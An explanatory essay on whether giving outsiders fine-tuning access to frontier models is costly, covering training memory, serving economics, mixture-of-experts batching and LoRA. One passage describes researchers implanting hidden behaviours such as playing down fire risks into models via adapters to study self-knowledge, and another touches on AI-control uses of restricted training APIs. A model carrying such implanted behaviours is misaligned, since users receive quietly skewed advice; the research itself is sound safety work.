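# Offering Outsiders Fine-Tuning Access to Frontier AI Models: Costs and Security

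## What fine-tuning access is and why its cost is disputed

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model, usually on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose. An insurer might fine-tune a general language model to sort claims. A safety researcher might fine-tune one to misbehave in a known way, then test whether anybody can detect it. Anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune a model that its developer has published for download. But the companies behind the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep those models on their own servers, so outsiders can fine-tune them only with the company's permission and on its machines. This arrangement is called fine-tuning access. Observers have disagreed since at least 2024 about whether it is cheap or ruinously expensive to provide, and the disagreement centers on a few facts about how models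 run.

### How a model trains and runs

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the model runs the input through its layers to predict the next token, and it repeats this for each token it writes. Running a finished model this way is called inference, or serving.

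During training, according to a DeepLearning.AI lesson titled *Fine tuning*, the input goes through the model's layers, a loss function measures how wrong the output is, and a backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the error, after which the weights change slightly. The backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much computation as just running the model on it. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it produces a new model as large as the old one. The main alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the weights fixed and learns a small correction to them, stored in a separate file called an adapter. Couch (2026), in *You probably don’t want to fine-tune*, calls LoRA probably the most common way to fine-tune a model.

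GPUs, the chips that do this work, can compute quickly only on data in their own memory. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion weights, each taking up one byte when the model is served, needs 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone. GPUs commonly used in data centres hold roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes each, so one running copy of the model, called a replica, needs between four and thirteen GPUs to hold its weights, plus memory for the text it is processing.

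The example model is also a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks. About 40 billion weights, 4% of the total, are active for any one token. This reduces the computation per token but not the memory required, because all the weights must stay loaded in case the next token uses a different 4%.

A company recovers the cost of that memory by sharing it among users. A replica processes many requests together in a batch, reading the weights it needs once for the whole batch instead of once per request. With enough traffic, each user pays for only a small share of the hardware. But ordinary batching works only if every request in the batch uses the same weights, so two customers with different fully fine-tuned models each need their own replica, even when it is idle.

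### What the outsider receives

An outsider who can only prompt a model sends it text and gets text back, without changing the model itself. Instructions and worked examples in the prompt can change the answers greatly, but they have to be sent again with every request.

With a managed fine-tuning API, the customer uploads training data, the provider runs its own training method, and the customer gets the right to send requests to the resulting model. *Fine-tuning in a world of APIs* (muellerzr, 2025) describes this as a trade of control for convenience, because the customer doesn't need to understand the training but also can't see what happened in it. OpenAI sold a well-known service of this type until it decided in May 2026 to wind down the self-serve version.

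Low-level training APIs give users back much of the control over training. Users write the training loop, choosing the examples, the loss function and when to update the model, while the provider's servers run the forward and backward passes. Tinker, from the start-up Thinking Machines, does this for openly available models. Redwood Research, a safety research group that had early access to Tinker, points out in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* that this design permits many types of machine-learning research without direct access to the model. Redwood thinks AI companies could use the same design to limit how many of their own researchers can access sensitive weights. Building an API for outsiders may therefore involve much the same engineering as improving internal security.

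If the provider allows it, the outsider can download the adapter and keep it. The file is far smaller than the model and useless without it, so the outsider still depends on someone who runs the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and is willing to load the adapter. Lecture slides from the University of Rochester explain that an earlier kind of adapter was attractive because one could swap the small added parts from task to task while keeping the same large model.

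The last option is a full copy of the weights. Its holder can run the model on any suitable hardware, inspect it, retrain it and pass it on, and the provider can no longer check what the holder does. A company that wants to keep its weights private can hardly offer copies to customers in general.

*Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which combines a review of published safety research with interviews, distinguishes three kinds of fine-tuning: supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of the desired answer), fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own attempts instead of example answers). It lists inspection of the model's parameters, or weights, as a separate kind of access. Its interviews suggest that insufficient access frequently limits research, but that the access a project needs varies greatly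 with its subject. "Fine-tuning access" on a provider's product page may therefore mean only supervised fine-tuning, which would not help a researcher who needs a custom loss function.

### Who wants to train the model

Paying customers want a model that does one job well and stays in service for as long as the job lasts. The job often requires broader skills than it seems to. In Couch's example, a model that classifies insurance claims from free text has to notice when two accounts of an accident conflict on the timeline, a skill that nobody may have thought to include in the training data. Losing too much general competence while gaining the new ability is called catastrophic forgetting. Customers therefore usually want a modest change to a strong model, but full fine-tuning produces an equally large file whether the change is modest or drastic.

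Safety researchers often have to change a model to study it. In an experiment Anthropic described in 2026, researchers first used LoRA to implant behaviours in a set of models, such as playing down fire risks, by training them on conversations that displayed those behaviours. They then trained a single further adapter jointly across all the models so that each would describe its implanted behaviour when asked whether it had any unusual characteristics. Prompting would be a poor substitute, because the model could read the instruction to play down fire risks in its prompt, and the experiment was meant to test self-knowledge. The experiment needed many altered models and a second adapter that worked on top of the first, which is more than a simple upload-and-train service provides.

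Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, and want to know the most that a model can do. A model may refuse a task, or perform badly because its developer never trained it on anything similar, but a short fine-tune can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, lists fine-tuning among the techniques that improve performance after pretraining (the long first phase of training), and warns that third-party evaluators already face significant constraints on access. In early 2024, for example, DeepMind let outside groups test two of its Gemini models before deployment but did not let them fine-tune either, according to the May 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.

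Not everyone who works on safety needs to fine-tune models. In *Third-party model access*, Nardo (2026) defines outsiders as external safety researchers, third-party auditors and others trying to make the future go well. He worries about a growing gap between the models they can use and those a company's employees can use. A longer post on the same theme, *Model access for third-parties*, ranks the lack of fine-tuning as the least severe of five causes of that gap. It argues that companies already train their models hard on tasks such as coding, and that the skill should carry over to outsiders' work. One commenter replied that this holds for people who use a model to speed up their work, but that fine-tuning APIs look much more important for people who study models. Both points seem right, and they imply that researchers' demand for fine-tuning is narrower than the general complaint about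 access suggests.

The groups also put different loads on a provider. There may be many customers, and they may keep their tuned models running for months. An evaluator may need only a handful of variants for a few weeks, but needs them before release, when the provider may not yet have built a fine-tuning service for the new model.

### The 2024 exchange

The dispute over cost began with a question to Anthropic. In the spring of 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman published *Questions for labs* on the forum LessWrong. It was a long list of safety questions that he had sent to AI companies in connection with AI Lab Watch, a project that scores their practices. Anthropic had written that it expected its work with METR, an organisation that evaluates models, to be straightforward, but that the work had required "significant science and engineering support". Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had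 called testing before deployment a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Stein-Perlman could understand a worry about leaks but did not see a hard engineering problem, since a company could "just share API access early, with fine-tuning".

One commenter agreed that inference access is cheap but objected that fine-tuning access can be "extremely expensive if implemented naively". The commenter said that LoRA, the cheap method, might not be available for a new model for some time, even inside the company. The outside groups could pay, but the commenter cautioned that the costs could be vast.

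One respondent asked whether the expense came from engineers' hours or computation, and doubted both. Companies run many internal fine-tuning experiments for safety work, so the respondent reasoned that the infrastructure should already exist, though making the tuned models available through an API might add some overhead. A few thousand sequences are often enough for a capability evaluation. At a thousand tokens each, that is a few million tokens, compared with the trillions used to pretrain a frontier model.

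The commenter who had raised the cost replied that the expense comes from running inference on the new weights if LoRA is not set up properly, and that companies may not do much fine-tuning internally after all. The first point, which concerns the cost of serving the tuned model rather than training it, is strong because a fully fine-tuned model cannot share the batches that make ordinary inference cheap. The second is weaker because neither side offered evidence about what companies do internally.

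Another comment described the fine-tuning that companies then offered. Fine-tuning for GPT-4 was in an experimental programme, Google offered it for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Anthropic's API did not include it but invited interested customers to ask. The comment suggested that custom fine-tuning might be hard to set up and that companies might often do so only during deployment. If so, Stein-Perlman was asking for the service when it was least likely to be ready.

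The exchange ended with a commenter asking whether the cost wasn't only about ten times that of the forward passes, even without LoRA. The commenter did not explain how they got this figure or make clear whether it referred to training the model or serving it afterwards. Ten is on the high side for training, because a forward and a backward pass together take about as much compute as three forward passes. No fixed multiple can be right for serving, because a replica ties up the same GPUs whether it answers one request an hour or a full batch every second. The cost per token therefore depends on traffic, and an evaluator's private copy gets very little.

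The same comment gave two reasons why the true figure might be much higher. Communication between machines could be slow, and the hardware could already be committed to the next pretraining run, with no way to swap the tuned model in and out. An evaluator's fee would not by itself solve the second problem, because the company would still lack free machines.

Later experience outside the large companies gives some support to the idea that the engineering is hard. Willison quotes the makers of Shisa V2 405B, a Japanese-focused model from 2025, who fully fine-tuned Meta's openly available Llama 405B. They called the training "extremely difficult" and knew of only three other groups that had published a full fine-tune of Llama 405B. That model has fewer than half the weights of the example model, although it uses all of them for every token. But their experience is weaker evidence about a company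 that has pretrained a frontier model, because such a company already owns the software and clusters that a small team must assemble. Its difficulty is more likely to be interrupting other work than learning how to train at that scale.

Anthropic's own complaint was about staff time, because full-time assistance to METR had, it said, diverted resources from its internal evaluations. A working fine-tuning API might reduce that burden or add to it, depending on how much help evaluators need to use it, but nobody in the thread pursued this. The first thing to establish is therefore whether staff time, training, or keeping replicas ready afterwards costs the most. The 2024 objection also applied only if LoRA is not set up properly, and it matters a good deal whether LoRA removes the serving cost or only reduces it.

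Stein-Perlman had conceded the risk of leaks at the start, but the discussion then dropped it. In 2026, a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* raised it again, warning that fine-tuning APIs might still expose sensitive intellectual property and add significant risk of misuse. The commenter thought the added risk would be manageable if far fewer outsiders than employees had access, say a fifth as many. That limit may work for evaluators, but it is harder to apply to a commercial service with thousands of customers, and reducing serving costs would not make such a service safer.

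## The cost of giving each customer a full copy of the model

A provider that offers full fine-tuning pays for both training and serving. Training ties up a large group of GPUs for a short time, and serving the resulting model ties up a smaller group for as long as the customer wants to use it. The 2024 exchange included no figures for either cost, but both are easy to estimate for the example model, which has 1 trillion weights and uses 40 billion of them for each token. The estimates assume Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory. The cloud company Nebius lists it at $5.40 per GPU-hour on demand in its *AI Cloud pricing*. Nebius charged $4.50 until 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

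### What training has to hold in memory

Training requires storing several numbers per weight, rather than the one needed for serving, because the optimizer (the procedure that changes the weights) stores extra numbers for each weight. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients (a gradient measures how a small change in the weight would change the error) and another of their squares, and uses both to calculate how far to move the weight.

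Most large training runs also use mixed precision. The GPUs do the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers, which are fast and compact, while the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because a single update is often too small to register in 16 bits. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, added up the result:

| What memory must hold | Bytes per weight | Example model |
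|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) gives the same breakdown and calls sixteen bytes a minimum. Holding sixteen terabytes takes at least 114 H200s, while serving the same model at one byte per weight takes eight. Since these GPUs usually come in machines of eight, a provider would need 15 machines, or 120 GPUs. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* says that full fine-tuning usually takes "an order of magnitude more accelerators" than running the model, which agrees with the ratio of 114 to eight, or about fourteen.

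The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce any of this, because Adam stores records for every expert. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) makes the same point about DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model that uses about 37 billion of its 685 billion weights for any token.

The count of 114 also leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. In the Megatron Core paper's example, which spreads DeepSeek-V3 over 256 GPUs, each GPU would need 199.5 gigabytes before engineers apply memory-saving methods, which is more than an H200 can hold. Activations take up 131 of those gigabytes. A small fine-tuning job can use smaller batches, or discard activations and recompute them, so it should need less memory for activations, but it will still need some.

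Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* reported that a company in September 2026 sought 128 H200s to pretrain and routinely fine-tune a model of 300 billion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, the memory needed would fit on only 35. The difference gives some idea of the margin that buyers want, though pretraining, which needs speed as well as memory, probably explains much of it.

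Engineers can also reduce the memory requirement. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek stored Adam's averages in 16 bits without observable loss of performance, which saves four bytes per weight. It kept gradients in 32 bits, which adds back two bytes per weight. With 16-bit working weights, the example model would then need 14 terabytes of memory and 100 GPUs.

Moving training state off the GPUs, known as offloading, saves more. *OOM* (2026) describes a system that does this for full training of mixture-of-experts models. The master copy and Adam's averages account for twelve of the sixteen bytes. If a provider kept all twelve in the machines' ordinary memory, the GPUs would have to hold only 4 terabytes, which fits on 29 H200s. But the machines in the September tender had 2,048 gigabytes of ordinary memory each, so holding the other 12 terabytes would take six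 machines, which have 48 GPUs. That is fewer than the 114 GPUs the standard method needs at minimum, but still six times the hardware needed to serve the model. Training would probably also run more slowly, because data would have to cross a slower link at every update.

### A small computation on a large cluster

The computation is tiny by comparison. Thinking Machines calculates that, for a single weight matrix, each token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight in the forward pass and twice that in the backward pass, or six operations per weight. Only active weights count, so the example model needs 240 billion operations per token. Training on 10 million tokens, several times what the respondent in 2024 thought an evaluation would need, takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

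An H200 might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, about 40% of its peak at 16 bits. At that rate, the job would take 6,000 GPU-seconds, or about 1.7 GPU-hours, and cost about $9. Spread perfectly over 120 GPUs, it would finish in 50 seconds. Customers rarely get the settings right on the first try, but even ten attempts with three passes through the data each would take only about 50 GPU-hours and cost about $270.

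But no single GPU can do the job for $9, because none can hold the model. The Aurora paper describes how training systems divide the optimizer's records among the GPUs. Each GPU updates its share, then sends the updated weights to the others so that all start the next step with the same model. Every GPU therefore has to be working at every step, and one failure can stop the run. Before the 50 seconds begin, someone has to assemble 15 working machines, connect them, load the weights and start the software.

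AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists reserved H200s at $5.97 to $6.87 per GPU-hour. At the lowest of these prices, 15 machines cost about $17,200 for a day. Customers pay for the whole reservation in advance, and in AWS's worked example, a customer who shuts down an hour early still pays the full fee. For its largest units, racks of up to 72 GPUs, AWS says it will report a fault but generally leave the machines running. To get a repair, the customer has to stop all work on the block and open a support case.

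A large AI company can pay less per job than someone who rents a cluster for a day, because it can keep a training cluster running and put customers' jobs through it one after another. If each job occupies the 120 GPUs for an hour, mostly for loading, checking and saving, it costs $648. That is about seventy times the cost of the computation itself, but still not a large sum. The 2024 respondent who doubted that training compute was the obstacle was therefore right, provided the company already has such a cluster and can spare it.

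Reinforcement learning costs more because the model must generate the text it learns from. Thinking Machines describes one experiment with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each. If we assume 1,000 tokens per attempt, that is 320 million tokens, and the training arithmetic for the example model would take about 53 GPU-hours. The provider must also generate those tokens from weights that change throughout the run, so it faces the cost of serving a private model before training has finished.

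### Why a model needs many users at once

Serving a model has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model can process all the prompt's tokens together, so how fast the GPUs do arithmetic limits the speed. In the second, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the GPUs have to fetch the active weights from memory again for every token.

Eight H200s can together read about 38 terabytes per second from their memory. For one user of the example model, each token requires reading 40 gigabytes of weights, which takes about one millisecond. The arithmetic takes about a fortieth of that, so the GPUs spend most of their time reading weights, and they use each weight once before discarding it.

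Batching spreads each read of the model's weights over many requests, but the batch has to be large before arithmetic becomes the limit. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyzes a DeepSeek-style model on 16 H20 GPUs and finds that memory traffic still limits decoding speed with 64 requests in the batch. Nvidia's H100 has far more arithmetic power relative to its memory speed than the H20, so the imbalance would be even greater on an H100.

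A mixture of experts makes batches harder to exploit, because different tokens use different experts. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) points out that batching such a model saves only on the weights that all tokens share, while the traffic for experts comes at full price. This is nearly true of small batches. In larger ones, tokens increasingly land on experts that another token is already using. If each token chooses k of E experts at random, the share of experts that a batch of B tokens needs is

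1 − (1 − k/E)^B.

If a model has 256 experts and each token uses eight, 64 tokens together use 87% of the experts. The same formula roughly describes the example model if we assume that each token has a 4% chance of needing any given weight. The table shows the results for eight H200s at $5.40 per GPU-hour. The speeds are upper limits because they ignore communication between GPUs and the memory traffic for the conversations.

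| Requests in the batch | Weights read per step | Most tokens per second | GPU cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 GB | 960 | $12.50 |
| 10 | 335 GB | 1,150 | $10.50 |
| 100 | 983 GB | 3,900 | $3.10 |
| 360 | 1,000 GB | 13,800 | $0.87 |

For the example model, increasing the batch from one request to ten barely reduces the cost per token. The same change would cut that cost by nearly 90% in a dense model, where every token uses every weight. The example model's savings become significant only when a batch is large enough to need nearly all the experts, because each further request then adds output without requiring many more weights to be read.

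The table stops at 360 because the eight GPUs run out of memory. They hold 1,128 gigabytes, and the weights take up 1,000. The remaining 128 gigabytes store the KV cache, the data the model keeps for every conversation in progress. *Think Before You Grid-Search* puts the cache at 70 kilobytes per token for its DeepSeek-style model. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's account of its own service, gives an average length of 4,989 tokens. At that length each conversation takes about 0.35 gigabytes, so 128 gigabytes hold about 360.

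Few customers could fill even that batch. DeepSeek's service generated 20 to 22 tokens per second for each request. To keep 360 requests running continuously at that speed, a customer would have to use about 650 million output tokens a day. DeepSeek's entire public service, including its website and app, produced 168 billion output tokens on the day in February 2025 that DeepSeek described. A customer who uses a million tokens a day doesn't keep even one request running all day.

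### How large an efficient deployment is

The companies that serve these models cheaply use many more than eight GPUs. The DeepSeek-V3 report gives a minimum unit of 32 GPUs for prefill and 320 for decoding. With so many, each GPU in the decoding group needs to hold only one expert per layer, and it receives requests from the whole group. Even then, according to the report, each expert usually handles no more than 256 tokens at a time, and memory access remains the bottleneck.

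DeepSeek later reduced the decoding group to 144 GPUs, each producing about 1,850 tokens per second, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Prefill still used 32 GPUs, so the complete unit shrank from 352 GPUs to 176.

The closest published match to the example model is Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. In *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), LMSYS, the group behind the open-source serving software SGLang, describes serving it on 128 H200s, 32 for prefill and 96 for decoding. Each eight-GPU decoding machine produced about 24,000 tokens per second. LMSYS put the cost at about $0.21 per million output tokens, with H200s at $2.30 an hour. That figure matches the cost of the 96 decoding GPUs alone, so it appears to exclude the cost of processing prompts. At $5.40 an hour, the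 same output costs $0.50.

Other deployments are of similar size. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a deployment on 96 H100s that cost $0.20 per million output tokens. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 tokens per second per GPU, 2.7 times its earlier H100 result, on a newer system that links 72 GPUs in one rack. An efficient unit is therefore roughly 9 to 44 times as large as the eight GPUs that are just enough to hold the example model, and 16 times as large for Kimi K2.

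Larger deployments get more output from each GPU, as *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains. LMSYS says its spread-out DeepSeek deployment achieved five times the throughput of the ordinary way of splitting a model on the same type of GPU. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) puts the experts on separate GPUs, so that several copies of the rest of the model can send requests to one set of experts. All of these designs depend on gathering more requests for each expert than a private copy with one customer can supply.

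A provider could give a customer one of the efficient units, but without enough traffic it would be worse than the small one. At $5.40 per GPU-hour, 128 GPUs cost almost $500,000 a month. The GPUs in such a group also have to keep running when they have no requests. The developers of vLLM, another open-source serving program, note that an unused GPU must run dummy passes so that the others can complete their exchanges.

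### The bill for one customer and for a hundred

The cheapest simple option is therefore to run one eight-GPU replica per customer continuously. That takes 5,760 GPU-hours over a 30-day month and costs $31,104. It would cost $34,400 to $39,500 at AWS's reserved prices, and would have cost $13,200 at LMSYS's price from mid-2025. The cost has risen because GPUs have become scarce. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that rents for H200s have risen 160% since January 2026.

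Giving a hundred customers private copies takes 800 GPUs and costs $3.1 million a month. The throughput figures in the Atlas Cloud account imply that DeepSeek's whole public service, used by millions, needed about 1,800 GPUs on the day the account describes. The hundred private copies would use nearly half as many, though the comparison is loose because DeepSeek was serving a smaller model on smaller chips.

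At a million output tokens a day, the private replica costs about $1,040 per million tokens, roughly 2,000 times the $0.50 of the shared deployment. At 650 million a day, it costs $1.60 per million, about three times the shared cost. The commenter who said in 2024 that the expense came from running inference on the new weights was right about any customer with light traffic and a copy that runs all the time.

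A provider could halve the memory each copy needs by storing the weights at four bits each. The example model would then fit on four H200s, for $15,600 a month. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* calculates that a four-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, needs an eight-GPU machine costing about $350,000, whereas a card with eight specialised chips could hold it for about $19,000 and serve one user. That might be enough for a researcher who wants to question one altered model. But rounding the weights to four bits can change how a model behaves, which matters to an evaluator who is supposed to test the version the public will use.

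### Loading copies only when someone needs them

An idle copy does not have to occupy GPUs, because it can be stored on disk. Storing one terabyte costs about $14 a month in Nebius's standard object storage and about $75 in its faster shared file system. The local disks on AWS's eight-H200 machines hold up to 30 terabytes, enough for about thirty copies of the example model.

If the model is loaded on demand for a customer who uses it for two hours on each of 22 working days, the replica runs for 44 hours a month instead of 720, and the GPUs cost about $1,900. Allowing five minutes for each start adds about $80. With storage, the total is around $2,000, which is 94% less than running the replica all month.

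The delay is short in principle. *Think Before You Grid-Search* describes a cluster whose machines can receive about 100 gigabytes per second over the network, so a one-terabyte copy could arrive in ten seconds. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, a guide to the software it has released, gives a peak of more than 40 gibibytes per second for one machine reading from its file system. At that speed, a copy would load in about 23 seconds. These are best cases. Slower storage would take minutes, and the serving software also needs time to start.

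A tuned copy has the same shape as the base model, so a provider could in principle keep the software running and replace only the weights. vLLM already moves experts between GPUs without restarting the model.

How much loading on demand helps depends on when the requests come. If a customer's application sends one request every ten minutes, the provider can keep the copy loaded all day and save nothing, or unload it after each request and make every user wait. A person running experiments may not mind waiting a minute at the start of the afternoon, but visitors to an insurer's website would. Loading on demand also doesn't increase the batch size, because each loaded copy still serves only one customer.

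Customers also tend to use their models at the same time. If a hundred of them use their copies for two hours each within the same eight-hour working day, 25 copies run at once on average, and more at the busiest times. Those 25 copies need 200 GPUs. If the provider has to keep 200 GPUs for them all month, it pays about $780,000, and its saving falls from 94% to 75%. It keeps the larger saving only if it can use the GPUs for other work at night.

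A company with a popular public model can keep its GPUs busy when a customer's copy is idle, since it can return them to the public service within minutes. A smaller provider trying to rent GPUs by the hour may find none. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring of 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that those who had secured capacity would not give it up despite higher prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

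### Evaluators and paying customers

Evaluators are much cheaper to serve than the hundred customers above, partly because their projects are shorter and partly because they can send all their questions at once. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each total 10 million tokens, which eight H200s could produce in 43 minutes for about $31 with 100 requests in the batch. If real software reached only a fifth of that speed, the test would take three and a half hours and cost about $150. Testing twenty altered versions of the model at that speed would cost about $3,000, plus $648 to train each one if the provider has a working queue.

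Tests of agents, in which the model carries out long tasks with software tools, fit this pattern less well. LMSYS reports that inputs in these tasks average 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. The notes on a 40,000-token conversation take up 2.8 gigabytes, so the example replica has room for only about 45 such conversations at once. The upper-limit cost roughly doubles, to about $6 per million tokens, and the replica also sits idle while agents wait for their tools.

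Testing by hand is the most wasteful use. Keeping five versions of the model loaded for three weeks, so that people can try to provoke bad behaviour at any hour, costs about $109,000. Loading them only for eight hours on each of 15 working days costs $26,000. Either sum is significant for an outside group with a small budget but negligible for a company that spends billions on hardware.

The last reply is that customers can pay, and some clearly can. A large firm with steady traffic might pay $31,000 a month for a model that does an important job well. It would probably need two replicas, so that a hardware fault doesn't stop its business. Customers with light traffic are priced out because they cannot share a batch with other customers.

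A provider that is short of GPUs may refuse even a rental price that covers its costs, because every machine it gives to one customer comes out of the shared service. According to the Atlas Cloud account, DeepSeek would have earned $562,000 a day if it had billed every token at its R1 price. That is a margin of 545% over cost, or revenue of about six and a half times cost. At that ratio, an eight-GPU replica that rents for $31,000 a month would displace about $200,000 of monthly sales. The real figure is surely lower, because DeepSeek gave much of its service away and few companies sell everything they can produce.

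GPU scarcity is also a greater obstacle than swapping the tuned model in and out, a concern one commenter raised in 2024. A terabyte loads in seconds or minutes, but the company still has to decide to take eight GPUs off other work, or 120 for the hour of training.

### How good the guess of ten times was

The 2024 guess that fine-tuning costs about ten times as much as the forward passes is somewhat low when measured in GPUs, since training needs about fourteen times as many. Ten is a fair estimate for an evaluator who loads a copy, sends a large batch and unloads it. At the upper-limit speed, the copy costs $3.10 per million output tokens, about six times the shared service's $0.50. At a fifth of that speed, it costs about thirty times as much as the shared service.

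For a replica that runs all month so that it can answer at any hour, the cost ratio is ten only if the customer uses about 200 million output tokens a day. At 10 million a day, the ratio is about 200. At one million a day, it is about 2,000, so the guess of ten is too low by a factor of about 200.

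## How LoRA works and when it matches full fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can avoid most of the cost of private copies, because it trains only a small correction to the provider's weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA*, because each tuned copy of GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, took up 350 gigabytes. But a provider that offers only LoRA will disappoint customers if the small correction can't capture what they want to teach the model.

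### The correction to one matrix

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, which are tables of numbers. At each layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers that represents the current token by a matrix W and passes on the result. Full fine-tuning changes W. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where A and B are two thin matrices, r is the rank, and α is a constant that the engineer chooses.

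Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and the rank is 16. A then has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, so it condenses the 8,192 input numbers to 16. B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, so it expands those 16 numbers into a correction to all 8,192 output numbers. A and B contain 131,072 numbers each, or 262,144 together. W contains 67.1 million, so LoRA trains 0.39% as many numbers as full fine-tuning.

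The product BA is as large as W and can change every number in W, but not independently. The correction to the output is always a mixture of the same 16 patterns, the columns of B, whatever the input. A higher rank allows more patterns but requires training proportionally more numbers. At rank 8,192 the restriction would disappear, but A and B together would contain twice as many numbers as W.

In each training step, the model takes a batch of examples, multiplies each input by W as usual, separately multiplies it by A and then B, and adds the two results. The loss function measures the error, and the backward pass carries an error signal from the last layer to the first. The signal also goes through the fixed W, because the gradients for A and B in earlier layers depend on that signal. But the software calculates gradients only for A and B, and the optimizer changes only them.

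Hu and colleagues initialize A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the tuned model starts out identical to the base model. Random numbers in both matrices would disrupt the model before training began. Training couldn't change either matrix if both started at zero, because each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor. With only B at zero, the first step changes B, and A starts to change at the second step.

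Dividing by r keeps the correction at a similar size when the rank changes. BA is the sum of r pieces, one for each column of B, so (1/r)BA is their average. In Thinking Machines' experiments, learning curves at different ranks were so similar early in training that the team worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank.

### What LoRA saves in training

For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token, each with an addition: N² for the forward pass, N² to carry the error signal to the previous layer and N² to calculate the gradient of W. LoRA skips the gradient of W, which leaves 2N², but adds three operations of Nr multiplications each for A and three for B. Thinking Machines calculates the total as 2N² + 6Nr, slightly more than two thirds of 3N². For the matrix above, that is 135 million multiplications at rank 16 instead of 201 million,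 or 67%. At rank 256, it is 73%.

This saving is small in dollars. Full fine-tuning of the example model on 10 million tokens takes about $9 worth of computation, and LoRA saves about $3 of that. Whether LoRA also saves time depends on the software. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 at 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU with LoRA, compared with 32.5 with full fine-tuning. But in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning on eight H100s. A and B add many small operations, and the team used a public library without optimizing it.

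Memory matters more because it determines how many GPUs a job needs. Of the 16 terabytes that full fine-tuning needs for the example model, 14 go to gradients, the master copy and Adam's running averages. LoRA needs these only for A and B. An adapter with 0.39% as many numbers as the model has 3.9 billion, which take up about 62 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The model's fixed weights take up another 2 terabytes in 16-bit form. The total fits on two eight-GPU machines instead of 15, with about 190 gigabytes left for activations. This lowers the hourly cost from $648 to $86. Hu and colleagues reported a smaller reduction for GPT-3, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

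LoRA does little to reduce the memory used by activations, which grows with batch size. This is why Biderman and colleagues found that it cut peak memory by about 40% with small batches but only about 15% with larger ones. For a model as large as our example, the fixed 16 bytes per weight in full fine-tuning take up so much memory that LoRA should still save most of the hardware on a small job.

The files a provider stores are also much smaller. Hu and colleagues reduced a tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, a hundred versions plus the base model would take 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. These adapters were unusually small because the team used rank 4 and adapted only two of the matrices in each layer. A provider can also add BA into W permanently. The merged checkpoint runs as fast as the base model, but it is a full-size copy and costs as much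 to serve as any other private copy.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3 and three smaller models. Many of their tests were short classification tasks, which Biderman and colleagues consider trivial for modern models. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) notes that early reports of parity often chose the best version of a model and scored it on the same data, and rarely tested differences for statistical significance.

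John Schulman and Thinking Machines published a broader comparison, *LoRA Without Regret*, in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. Their main datasets were Tulu3, which teaches models to follow instructions, and OpenThoughts3, which contains worked reasoning. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and, for every condition, tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each update moves the trained numbers. They measured log loss rather than test scores. Log loss is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct next token.

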